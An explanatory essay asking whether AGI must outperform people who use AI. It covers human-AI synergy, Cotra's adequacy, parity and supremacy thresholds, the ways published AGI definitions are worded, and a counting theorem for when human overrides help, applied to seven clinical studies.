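# Must AGI outperform people who work with AI? When humans stop being needed as partners or supervisors

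## What is the difference between beating people and beating people who use AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ on whom the system has to beat and how independently it has to work. The simplest comparison gives the same task to a person and an AI system and looks at which does better. But a person working with the system may do better than either alone, so an AI system can do much better than an unaided person and still do worse than a person who uses it. As long as that is the case, anyone who wants the best result has a reason to keep a person involved.

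Suppose an insurer has 100 claims to check for fraud. An experienced examiner without AI classifies 70 of them correctly. An AI system working alone, with no human input after the task is set, gets 80 right. The examiner and the system together (a human-AI team) get 88. The AI beats the examiner by 10 claims, but an insurer that dismissed her for that reason would end up with 8 fewer correct classifications than the team achieves. This can happen because the examiner and the AI make different mistakes. She knew better on some of the 20 claims the AI got wrong, and she corrected more of its answers than she spoiled.

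If the first two scores stay the same but the team gets 80, the examiner adds nothing. She may have accepted every verdict the AI produced, or she may have corrected five and introduced errors in five others. If the team gets 77, she makes the results worse, and the insurer would do better to let the system run by itself.

| Team's score | Compared with the person alone (70) | Compared with the AI alone (80) | If the person leaves |
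|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | +18 | +8 | 8 points lost |
| 80 | +10 | 0 | no change |
| 77 | +7 | −3 | 3 points gained |

### Augmentation, synergy and the cost of the person

The team beats the unaided examiner in every row of the table, including the one where she makes the result worse than the AI's alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, uses "human augmentation" for a team that does better than the person alone. It reserves "human-AI synergy" for a team that does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which only the team scoring 88 does. Many papers call synergy "complementarity". *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), for instance, defines complementary team performance as accuracy above that of either the AI or the human acting independently.

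Measuring augmentation is reasonable where law, ethics or safety rules out using the AI alone. Elsewhere, as Vaccaro and her co-authors point out, people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams usually assume that the team beats both the person and the AI, because otherwise one would just use the better of the two. An experiment that never runs the AI alone can't distinguish the 88 from the 77. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 comparisons between teams and unaided people from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of those comparisons included a score for the AI alone.

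The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had online workers label 30 items each, either unaided or with the output of a mock AI that the experimenters had fixed to be right on 22 of the 30 (73%). Some of the assisted workers also saw a warning whenever an item belonged to a type on which the AI often failed. One task was to spot fake hotel reviews and another was to identify birds. Vaccaro and colleagues give the three scores for both:

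| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Measured by augmentation, the reviews team did better, gaining 14 points against the birds team's 9. But removing the people raises accuracy on reviews by 4 points and lowers accuracy on birds by 17. These numbers are better as an illustration than as evidence about teams in general, because each condition had about 25 workers and the experimenters had told the assisted ones that the AI was 90% accurate. Differing strengths make synergy possible but don't guarantee it, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues about research work. One reason is that human and machine judgments may both rest on the same literature and the same conventional assumptions, in which case a second opinion adds little new information.

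For birds, the synergy is 9 rather than 17 because synergy is measured against the stronger side, which was the person. The marginal human contribution is what a person adds to an AI system, calculated as the team's result minus both the AI's result alone and the cost of including the person. When the AI is the stronger side, as in the case that matters for AGI, this equals the synergy minus that cost.

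Whether the examiner is worth including can depend on her fee. If each extra correct verdict is worth $100 to the insurer, her 8 points bring in $800. At a fee of $1,000 for the batch, her marginal contribution is minus $200, even though the team is more accurate. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors may be extremely expensive, so it may be worth including people who prevent them even where the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. A simple count of correct answers would miss this. The three-way comparison also doesn't help with tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone, and their review excludes such tasks.

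### Partners and supervisors

The examiner might read the handwritten claims herself and leave the typed ones to the AI, which makes her a partner, someone who does part of the work. Or the AI might handle all 100 claims while she checks, approves, corrects or stops what it does, which makes her a supervisor. As AI systems improve, people could stop being needed in one of these roles well before the other.

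Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make a related distinction based on what causes the output. A person is a "gate" if the process produces no decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. A supervisor can be either. The examiner is a gate if the AI's verdicts take effect only once she signs them, however routine the signature, and a switch if they take effect after an hour unless she objects. One person can also hold several roles. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the driver has to confirm lane changes and may override the choice of route, but emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct.

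It follows that a person can be indispensable to a procedure and useless to its result. A company rule that every claim needs a signature makes the examiner a gate whether the team scores 88 or 77. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar point from the side of the machine. They treat autonomy, the extent to which a developer designs an AI system to operate without its user's involvement, as a decision separate from the system's capability. A very capable system that has to consult its user before every action has low autonomy. Feng and colleagues sort the possible arrangements by the user's role:

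- an operator plans the work and calls on the AI for help;
- a collaborator divides the tasks with it;
- a consultant gives feedback and direction while the AI does the planning and execution;
- an approver or an observer has less to do still.

The first two roles are partners, the last two are supervisors, and the consultant is somewhere in between. The same model with the same tools can work with a person in any of the five roles, so the presence of people in a workflow is weak evidence that the AI needs them.

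Supervisors are also harder to score than partners. A supervisor who holds a switch but never uses it changes no output, so her measured contribution is zero. Baum and Laux argue that she is still not idle, because she would have stopped a defective output if there had been one. A test on 100 ordinary claims could miss most of her value, if she has any.

### Removing people from a whole sector

Real work consists of many tasks that depend on each other, and an AI system may be better than people at some and very bad at others. Ajeya Cotra, who writes forecasts of AI progress on the blog Planned Obsolescence, therefore applies the removal test to whole sectors of the economy. She asks how much output a sector would lose if its people could no longer work in it, and separately, how much it would lose without its machines.

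Cotra uses farming as an example. If nobody could do any farm work, the seed drills and combine harvesters would sit idle, yields would fall by 100%, and we would starve, just as our ancestors would have in the year 1000. If we instead kept the people but lost the tractors, weeders and tillers, she guesses yields would fall by well over 90%.

Those two losses add up to more than 190% because most of the harvest depends on both people and machines, so it counts towards both losses. A tractor ploughs nothing without a driver, and the driver ploughs very little without the tractor. Economists call inputs of this kind complements. If people and machines worked separate fields instead, the losses would add up to 100%. For example, if people with hand tools brought in 60 tonnes and driverless machines brought in 40, losing the people would reduce the harvest by 60% and losing the machines would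 reduce it by 40%. Because people and AI can also be complements, a large gain from using AI is weak evidence of how well the AI would manage alone.

Cotra identifies three thresholds. P is the share of output a sector would lose without its people, and M is the share it would lose without its AI systems.

- *Adequacy* is the first point at which P drops below 100%. The machines can just barely keep production going unaided, and removing the people would still be a catastrophe. Cotra expects this moment to be hard to spot, since nobody would bother to hand a sector over to AI systems that might barely manage it.
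- *Parity* is the first point at which M exceeds P: losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. People will probably still be better at many important subtasks when this happens, so P may remain large.
- *Supremacy* is the first point at which P falls below zero. Output would rise if the people left.

She had earlier defined full automation for one sector, AI research and development, in a Planned Obsolescence post of predictions for 2026. AI research counts as (nearly) fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on the relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", and in the later post she places it somewhat beyond parity.

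"Full automation" in this sense is quite far from supremacy, because a team of people and AI could still clearly beat the AI alone. A slowdown of 25% means that a year's worth of progress takes sixteen months, a delay that a company in a race would probably pay a lot to avoid. In Cotra's description of how it would feel, human researchers still set broad goals, each worth many person-years of work, and teams of thousands of AI agents run the experiments.

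The insurer's claims department can serve as a check, although its figures are test scores rather than rates of progress. Removing the examiner lowers the team's score of 88 by 8 points, or about 9%, while removing the AI lowers it by 18 points, or about 20%. The department is past parity and well within the 25% limit, but its examiner still improves the result.

### Three periods, at different times in different fields

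*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) divides the history of a field into three stages by comparing how well people, AI systems and human-AI teams perform. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI systems, though the systems start to help a little at some point. In the cyborg period, human-AI teams outperform both unaided people and AI alone. In the AI period, AI systems outperform people and do about as well as teams, and the human contribution is "negligible to negative".

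The stages begin and end at different times in different fields. Writing in 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar put high-level organisational decisions in the human period; programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period; and chess, Go and shogi in the AI period. They think some fields may never reach the AI period and others may jump straight to it, so there would be no single date on which people stop being useful partners. The order in which fields change also matters. For example, they would prefer AI to speed up coordination between people before it speeds up the growth of AI's own power.

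A comment under the post restates the periods as a budget problem, which makes them easier to apply. Someone has $1,000 for a project. In the human period, the best plan spends all of it on human labour. In the cyborg period, it splits the money between people and AI, and neither share would drop to zero even if its price changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of the money goes to AI, and moving a dollar to a person makes the result worse. Using a budget also fixes a flaw in the three-way comparison, which leaves out the cost of the examiner's time. A fair comparison is between the team and an AI system that can spend the person's wages on extra computing.

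Kulveit and Hadshar's scheme is coarser than Cotra's at both ends. Their middle period covers most of her scale. By the ranking alone, it includes both a farm whose machines can do nothing without people and an AI company that would slow by only 20% without its staff. At the far end, "negligible to negative" covers two outcomes that Cotra separates. A claims team that scores 80 and one that scores 77 are both in the AI period, but only the second meets her condition for supremacy, that output rises when the people leave.

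Counting cost narrows this last gap. Cotra illustrates supremacy with chess, where she grants that a person who accepts the computer's choice on every move can still draw against another computer. She counts that person as deadweight anyway, because she measures games won per dollar. If the person's time costs money, a team that only ties the computer is worse than the computer alone, and by that measure the 80-point team should drop its examiner too.

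Neither scheme makes clear how to classify people who supply the goals. The same commenter says that even in an AI period, the people who give their preferences and feedback to a well-aligned system (one that reliably pursues what they want) remain a very valuable part of it. The commenter is unsure whether that arrangement belongs to the cyborg period or the AI period.

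## Must a system beat human-AI teams to count as AGI?

None of the best-known definitions of AGI requires a system to outperform human-AI teams. They compare an AI system with "humans", "human workers" or "skilled adults", usually without specifying whether those people may use AI themselves. If an AI gets 80 insurance claims right and an examiner gets 70, the AI outperforms the examiner, even if the two get 88 right when they work together.

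The omission mattered less when people first wrote these definitions. Two of the wordings below date from 2016 and 2018, when few lawyers or programmers had an AI system that could do much of their work. Many now have one, so whether a given system qualifies can depend on what "humans" means.

### What each definition compares

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the system has to work largely by itself and do better than people. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the charter to mean that you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. That reading covers an employer choosing between an AI and a human, but not one who would rather hire both. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter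 than humans", which a system could satisfy while needing constant direction.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, sets a stricter standard for the machine. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The same sentence appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the group's first survey. Under this definition, machines must be better at every task, rather than most, and also cheaper. The researchers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. But "unaided" applies only to the machines, so the workers might have no AI or the best available.

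Some respondents answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, which compared machines with the same human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines beating those workers at all tasks by 2047 and at all occupations by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for the gap of almost 70 years. It would seem to be an effect of framing if both questions describe the same event, but they also think respondents may have taken the question about occupations to require actual adoption of AI, despite the instructions. Neither question was about human-AI teams, so neither date is a forecast of when people will stop improving the work of AI.

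Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework separates how well a system performs from how independently it works. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent people. "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile of those adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert AGI" the 90th. They think OpenAI's threshold fits better at "Exceptional AGI", two levels above "Competent".

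This framework rates autonomy on a separate scale. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the scale runs from no AI, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to fully autonomous agent. A more capable system makes more of these arrangements possible, but people still choose among them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, rates the framework highly for stating explicitly that autonomy is not a condition of the AGI rating. A system at the 90th percentile could therefore be an Expert AGI even if it only worked as a consultant. Morris and colleagues also include knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help among the abilities a general system needs.

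The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term AGI and uses narrower milestones instead. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. A footnote specifies that the AI, working alone with 5% of the company's computing power, must be as productive as "only human coders with no AIs". Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) redefined the milestone as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

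The new wording makes nearly the same comparison, between the value of the AI to a company without engineers and the value of the engineers to a company without AI. This is what Cotra calls parity. A system could reach the project's next milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", and still do better work with a human colleague. That milestone is supposed to make all human researchers "obsolete", but according to its footnote, the AI's judgment about which experiments to run only has to match that of a staff whose members are all as good as the best human researcher.

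| Definition | Whom the AI has to match or beat | Must it work alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "humans", tools unspecified | Yes ("highly autonomous") |
| AI Impacts survey | "human workers", tools unspecified | Yes ("unaided machines") |
| Levels of AGI | a percentile of skilled adults, tools unspecified | No, autonomy has a separate scale |
| Automated coder, 2025 wording | coders with no AI | Yes |

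### Three meanings of "humans"

**People with no AI.** This gives the most stable target, but a reader of Todd's essay objects that human ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time allowed. A mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with software such as Mathematica. Ruling out AI while allowing Mathematica is a convention, although a workable one if the test states it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the "Levels of AGI" framework, also finds that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance, so it can be hard to establish even that a system beats people without AI across the full range of tasks.

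**People with today's AI.** This comparison is closer to how people now work, but the standard rises with each better model, because the model also improves its users' results. Suppose the insurer's examiner gets 88 claims right with her current AI, and a new model passes by getting 90 right by itself. A month later she starts using the new model and together they get 93, so the model no longer passes even though it hasn't changed. Whether a system qualifies would then depend on how big each improvement is and how quickly people adopt it, and neither has much to do with generality.

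One remedy is to fix the date of the comparison, as the AI Futures Project does when it asks how its hypothetical systems would perform if they were dropped into the present day. This keeps the human-AI teams they compete with constant, but the work also changes over time. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, considers measuring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can handle. As AI improves, it completes the requests it can handle and leaves open the ones it can't, so the score stays close to zero however good the AI gets. Job descriptions similarly shift towards whatever AI can't yet do, so "most economically valuable work" may cover different work in 2030 than it did in 2018.

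**People with the AGI itself.** Here the rival is a person using the very system under test, and this is what the harder test for AGI would require a system to beat. Let A be the result of the AI alone, T the result of the team, and c the cost of including the person, all in the same units. The AI wins if

A > T − c, which is the same as T − A − c < 0.

The left side of the second inequality is the marginal human contribution, so the system passes only if that contribution is negative. If people always knew when to leave the AI's answer alone, T would never fall below A, and the AI could beat the team only on cost.

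This kind of test measures whether the human is redundant. The AI is on both sides of the comparison, so improving it may not bring it any closer to passing. The insurer's AI scores 80 in all three earlier cases, but it fails if the team scores 88 and passes if the team scores 77, depending only on how the examiner uses its answers. The mock AI that labelled hotel reviews and birds is an even clearer example. It was a set of prepared answers with no generality, yet it beat its team on the reviews and lost to it on the birds.

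OpenAI probably doesn't mean to compare AGI with human-AI teams. According to OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, the human role becomes more important as AI systems become more capable, and a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". If such decisions count as part of the work, and "humans" in the charter means people using the AGI, then OpenAI expects never to build AGI.

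### The case for the harder test

An employer who already has the AI chooses between using it alone and using it with a worker, not between the AI and a worker without it. A government deciding how many officials it needs faces the same choice. Only the harder test compares the AI alone with the AI and a worker together.

The automated coder has the same weakness. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* objected that no company will ever choose between losing all its engineers and losing all its AI, since for a long time either loss would put it out of business. A reply on the project's behalf, in an AI Futures Project comment thread, conceded the point and asked for a better idea, because the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. On the forum LessWrong, another reader of the update asked whether AI might make software development 10 or 100 times faster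 before companies could lay off their engineers. If so, AI could be far ahead of unaided engineers while companies still had good reason to employ them.

The consequences people associate with AGI also depend on whether people remain necessary. Todd defends the human level as a threshold by arguing that AI with narrower abilities is a tool that makes people more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the labour force. He thinks such AI could lead to explosive growth or human disempowerment. But an AI that beats every unaided expert might still be most valuable when an expert uses it, so passing that easier test wouldn't show whether it had stopped being a tool.

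The harder test, whether a system beats human-AI teams, is an imperfect guide to dismissals because it doesn't measure how many people are worth keeping. An insurer with 100 examiners might find that two of them catch nearly everything the AI misses. It would dismiss the other 98, but the AI would still fail the test because those two examiners working with it would outperform the AI alone.

### The case against it

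The obvious objection to the harder test is that a system could beat every unaided expert in every field and still not count as AGI, because some expert could improve its work slightly. Such a system would be general and intelligent in any ordinary sense. It would also meet the performance condition of every definition in the table, at least if the people it is compared with have no AI.

The test also penalises qualities that people want in an AI system. Imagine two systems that write equally good engineering reports, one in clear steps and the other in a form nobody can follow. A reviewer can improve the clear report but not the obscure one, so the obscure system passes more easily, although it is no more capable. A system that knows when to ask a person for help is also at a disadvantage. Morris and colleagues count that ability towards generality, but on this test every answer that improves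 the system's work counts against it.

### A system better than any lawyer

Suppose a landlord needs a lease. A panel of judges would give the best human lawyer's draft 80 points out of 100 and gives the AI's draft 90. The landlord then spends ten minutes telling the AI that he wants to keep the right to use the garage and would rather have a reliable tenant than a high rent. The AI revises the lease, and the score rises to 95. Say his time is worth one point.

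The AI beats every unaided lawyer by at least 10 points. It fails the harder test because the landlord's help adds 4 points after costs. That seems like the wrong verdict on its legal ability, since the landlord contributed no legal skill. He supplied facts and preferences that a human lawyer would also have asked for, and needing to interview clients doesn't count against a lawyer's ability. If he had included the same comments in his original instructions, they would have been part of the task, and the AI would have passed.

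A fairer comparison gives both sides the same access to the client. *Toward Better AI Milestones* proposes a similar rule for a household robot, allowing it about as much support as a house-sitter would need, including a brief talk with the homeowner. Second Thoughts rules out a human editor for an AI novelist, even though most human authors have one, because the editor would make the result harder to interpret. The rule should depend on whether the person makes up for skill the AI lacks. An editor who repairs the plot might do so, but a client who explains what he wants does not.

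If both sides have the client's comments, the harder test can show whether a lawyer still improves the AI's work. If a lawyer reads the 95-point lease and can't improve it, the law firm has no reason to pay her for drafting, even though the client still matters. The harder test is meant to detect this, but a test that counts the client's help against the AI would miss it.

Suppose an hour of her time raises the lease from 95 to 97. The owner of an office tower will pay for those two points, but someone letting a spare room won't. The same AI then passes the test for the room's lease and fails it for the tower's, though its legal ability is the same. This is a good reason to measure people's contribution separately, for a named role and kind of work, and to use "AGI" as the published definitions mostly do, for AI that outperforms skilled people working without it.

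### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, lists serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was still a decade or more away. She thinks the definitions have diverged because AI is superhuman at some things and poor at others, so a system can meet one definition and fall well short of another.

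Much of the argument in early 2026 was about autonomy. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed in a post on Planned Obsolescence. She granted that AI agents surpass human experts on one-shot tasks, but said they did worse on long, open-ended projects such as running a profitable vending machine business, partly because they lagged behind people at learning on the job and at long-term memory. Todd similarly argued against calling Claude Code or GPT-5.3 AGI, because they had trouble with anything that takes more than a couple of days. Both were judging the models of that time, and much of their objection would not apply to a later model that could run a project for months. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes that requirement in its definition. It says the AI has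 to automate nearly all non-physical work to an expert standard, including complicated projects that take months.

Todd concedes that AI models can do things most people can't, such as win gold at the mathematics Olympiad. But he doesn't think beating randomly selected people is very interesting, because employers hire specialists. Neither he nor Cotra asks whether the models could beat specialists who use them.

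Cotra prefers to forecast a different milestone, a "self-sufficient" AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This milestone requires full autonomy, but it doesn't require AI to beat human-AI teams, because people might still add a great deal to the systems' work when the systems first become able to survive without them.

The definition has also mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an agreement, revised in October 2025, that gives Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares AGI, and requires an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. The panel could approve a system that specialists were still improving every day if it took "humans" to mean people without AI. But if it took the word to mean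 people using OpenAI's own system, it would have to refuse until those specialists were no longer worth their cost.

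## When does adding a person to an AI system improve the result?

A simple argument suggests that adding a person can never make an AI system's results worse. The person sees the AI's answer before the team commits to one, so she can always accept it. If she accepts every answer, the team scores the same as the AI alone. If she overrides the AI only when she knows better, the team scores higher.

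The argument is right that a person could match the AI by always following its advice, but she would then add nothing to the result. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that people working with a more accurate AI could improve their own results this way. They then ask why such a person should be involved at all, unless law or ethics calls for it.

A person can improve on the AI's answers only by overruling some of them, but then the pair is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the AI alone, because people also overrule correct answers. Even a person who sometimes knows better than the AI may be unable to tell when. Suppose her judgment beats the AI's in only one case out of 1,000. If she picks out ten suspicious cases, including that one, and overrules the AI on all ten, she fixes one answer and may spoil nine.

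This problem predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing expert judgment with statistical formulas. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* summarises a study from the book in which graduate students, working as counselors, predicted students' grades. Counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. They could have matched the formula by copying it. Seeing its prediction did help the weaker counselors, who ended up predicting as well as the good ones, so the study found augmentation without synergy.

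### Counting the disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when overruling pays. Their result is for tasks with two possible answers, such as fraud or no fraud. It assumes that when the person and the AI agree, the team gives the answer they agree on. For the insurer's examiner, each claim then goes one of three ways:

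- She and the AI agree. The team gives the AI's answer and does exactly as well as the AI.
- They disagree and the AI's answer prevails. Again the team does exactly as well as the AI.
- They disagree and her answer prevails. If she is right, the team gains a claim that the AI would have got wrong. If she is wrong, the team loses a claim that the AI would have got right.

Only claims where her answer prevails can separate the team from the AI, so:

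team's score − AI's score = (times she prevailed and was right) − (times she prevailed and was wrong)

The team beats the AI if and only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements where the team adopts the person's answer. Campagner and colleagues call this condition "human correction". Likewise, the team beats the person if and only if the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements where the team adopts the AI's answer. When the AI is the more accurate of the two, a team that beats the AI also beats the person, so synergy, in which the team beats both, requires only human correction.

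The insurer's figures show how demanding this is. The examiner got 70 claims right alone, the AI got 80, and together they got 88. Suppose both were right on 58 claims, both were wrong on 8, and they disagreed on the other 34, where she was right on 12 and the AI on 22. Suppose also that her answer prevailed on 12 of those 34, and that she was right on 10 of them and wrong on 2. This adds 10 correct answers to the AI's 80 and loses 2, for a total of 88.

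If she had insisted on her own answer in all 34 disagreements, the score would have dropped to 70. On a two-answer task, the more accurate party must be right in most disagreements, because the claims they agree on affect both scores equally. So a person working with a more accurate AI is usually wrong when she disagrees with it. She can improve the result only by picking out the minority of disagreements in which she is right.

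If we relax the assumption that there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong when they disagree, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the number of errors. The person then still needs to fix more answers than she spoils, but she needn't be right in half the cases where she overrules the AI. An examiner who is usually wrong when she overrules the AI might also be worth having if the errors she prevents do more harm than the ones she introduces.

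The theorem is mostly a way of counting who was right. It can't be used to predict whether a team will succeed, because someone has to know the correct answers before anyone can count. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make the same criticism of measures of complementarity in general. These measures summarise past cases and don't show a doctor whether to trust herself or the AI about the patient in front of her. The count does show where a team gained or lost.

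### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw an AI system's output and made a final decision. The last two columns of counts below cover only decisions in which the clinician disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Prevailed, right | Prevailed, wrong | AI system |
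|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 | simulated |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 | simulated |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 | simulated |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 | simulated |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 | real |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 | simulated |
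| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 | real |

Only the last three of the seven studies showed synergy. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists' answer prevailed over the AI's 440 times and was wrong slightly more than half the time, a net loss of 36 correct decisions. The team scored 0.77, while the AI alone would have scored 0.80. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists' answer prevailed 1,205 times and was right 79% of the time. That team scored 0.80, higher than either the endoscopists or the AI alone.

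The full shortfall in the MRI study was 46 decisions rather than 36, because the assumption about agreement didn't quite hold. Radiologists abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared 11 times, and abandoning a shared diagnosis fixed a mistake only once. A more general theorem by Campagner and colleagues allows for this by requiring the person's net gain from disagreements to exceed the net loss from changing answers on which both parties agreed. The X-ray team met this condition comfortably, gaining 36 decisions from the clinicians' successful disagreements and losing 6 from changing shared answers.

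In all four failures, the clinicians kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of their disagreements with the AI. The paper attributes the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the clinicians seem to have had something closer to the opposite problem. In the MRI study, the radiologists kept their own answer in 87% of their 507 disagreements with the AI, including 238 of the 284 in which the AI was right and they were wrong. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made the clinicians less likely to change their answer.

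The radiologists also had little sense of when to hold firm against the AI. They were right in 44% of all their disagreements with it and in 46% of those where they held firm, which is hardly better than if they had chosen at random when to hold firm. The colorectal endoscopists were right in 58% of their disagreements but in 79% of those where they held firm. Part of their advantage came from working with a weaker AI, but they were also much better at judging when to hold firm.

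People can benefit from AI advice without taking it well. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians who were wrong rejected the AI's correct answer 345 times and accepted it 174 times. The team still achieved synergy, by a small margin, because when clinicians and the AI disagreed, the clinicians were right in most of the cases where they kept their own answer, and the AI was right in most of the cases where they switched to its answer.

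Steyvers and Kumar distinguish teams that fail because their members have nothing to offer each other from teams that fail because the person uses the AI badly. In the MRI study, the radiologist, the AI or both were right in 95% of decisions, so a team that settled every disagreement correctly would have scored 0.95. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a similar benchmark, which no team can beat by only choosing between its members' answers. That seems too strict as a test of whether to keep the person, because the scan may not have contained the evidence needed to settle each disagreement. But it does show that the MRI team had plenty of room to improve.

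Most important for the question about AGI, the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI in all three successful studies, and human correction failed in all four studies where the AI was more accurate. Under the theorem, a less accurate person can improve a more accurate AI, as the insurer's examiner does, but none of these studies found an example.

Seven studies are too few to show that it can't happen, and these have other weaknesses. Five used a simulated AI. The two that used real systems both found synergy, but in both the AI was also weaker than the people, so it is hard to tell whether the synergy came from using a real system or from the AI being weaker. In the X-ray study, the clinicians' lead over the AI was three decisions out of 288. Cabitza and Campagner also co-wrote the original papers behind six of the seven studies, and they present their analysis as an illustration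 rather than a controlled test.

### Making different mistakes

A person can correct an AI only where she is right and it is wrong. Ferrario describes an impossibility result by Donahue and colleagues that makes this precise. The result assumes that cases are sorted into types and that the team does no better on each type than its better member. Under that assumption, the team can't beat the AI if the AI is at least as good as the person on every type. To improve on the AI, the examiner must therefore be better than it on some type of claim, such as handwritten ones, or be able to tell claims of the same type apart, which the assumption rules out.

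Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much human and machine judgments differ. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and bicycles, and distorted each at four levels of noise. They had five neural networks and 145 people classify the images. The people made nearly 29,000 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. On some images, all six people who saw them were confident and correct but at most one network was right, while on others most of the networks were right and almost all the people were wrong.

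The researchers then estimated how strongly two classifiers' confidence correlated across images, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and about 0.4 for a person and a network. A network's opinion therefore gave a person more new information than another person's opinion of similar quality would have.

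That experiment used older image-recognition networks, and language models may be more like us, since they learn from what people write. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The 0.96 figure probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters were, because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

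Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. For example, telling the model to reason against the expected view lowered the correlation on future events from 0.96 to 0.50. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and task turned a positive correlation negative. The sign matters for people who don't know how good their AI is. If the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated and the AI's predictions are at least somewhat informative, the person is guaranteed to gain from using the AI. If the correlation is positive, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a worse person. The gain is relative to the person working alone, so the result concerns augmentation rather than synergy.

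### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of a useful disagreement. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. She should overrule the formula, however good its record, because it didn't take the leg into account. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* reports his warning that mental health professionals rarely have information as clear as a broken leg, and so could rarely, if ever, justify departing from a valid formula.

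The broken leg is unusual because the clinician has a fact that the formula lacks and knows that this fact settles the question. Campagner and colleagues use "broken leg" more loosely, for any case in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. The knee MRI study had 223 such cases, and the radiologists kept the correct diagnosis in 202 of them. They still lowered the team's score, because they were just as reluctant to change their diagnosis when they were wrong and the AI was right.

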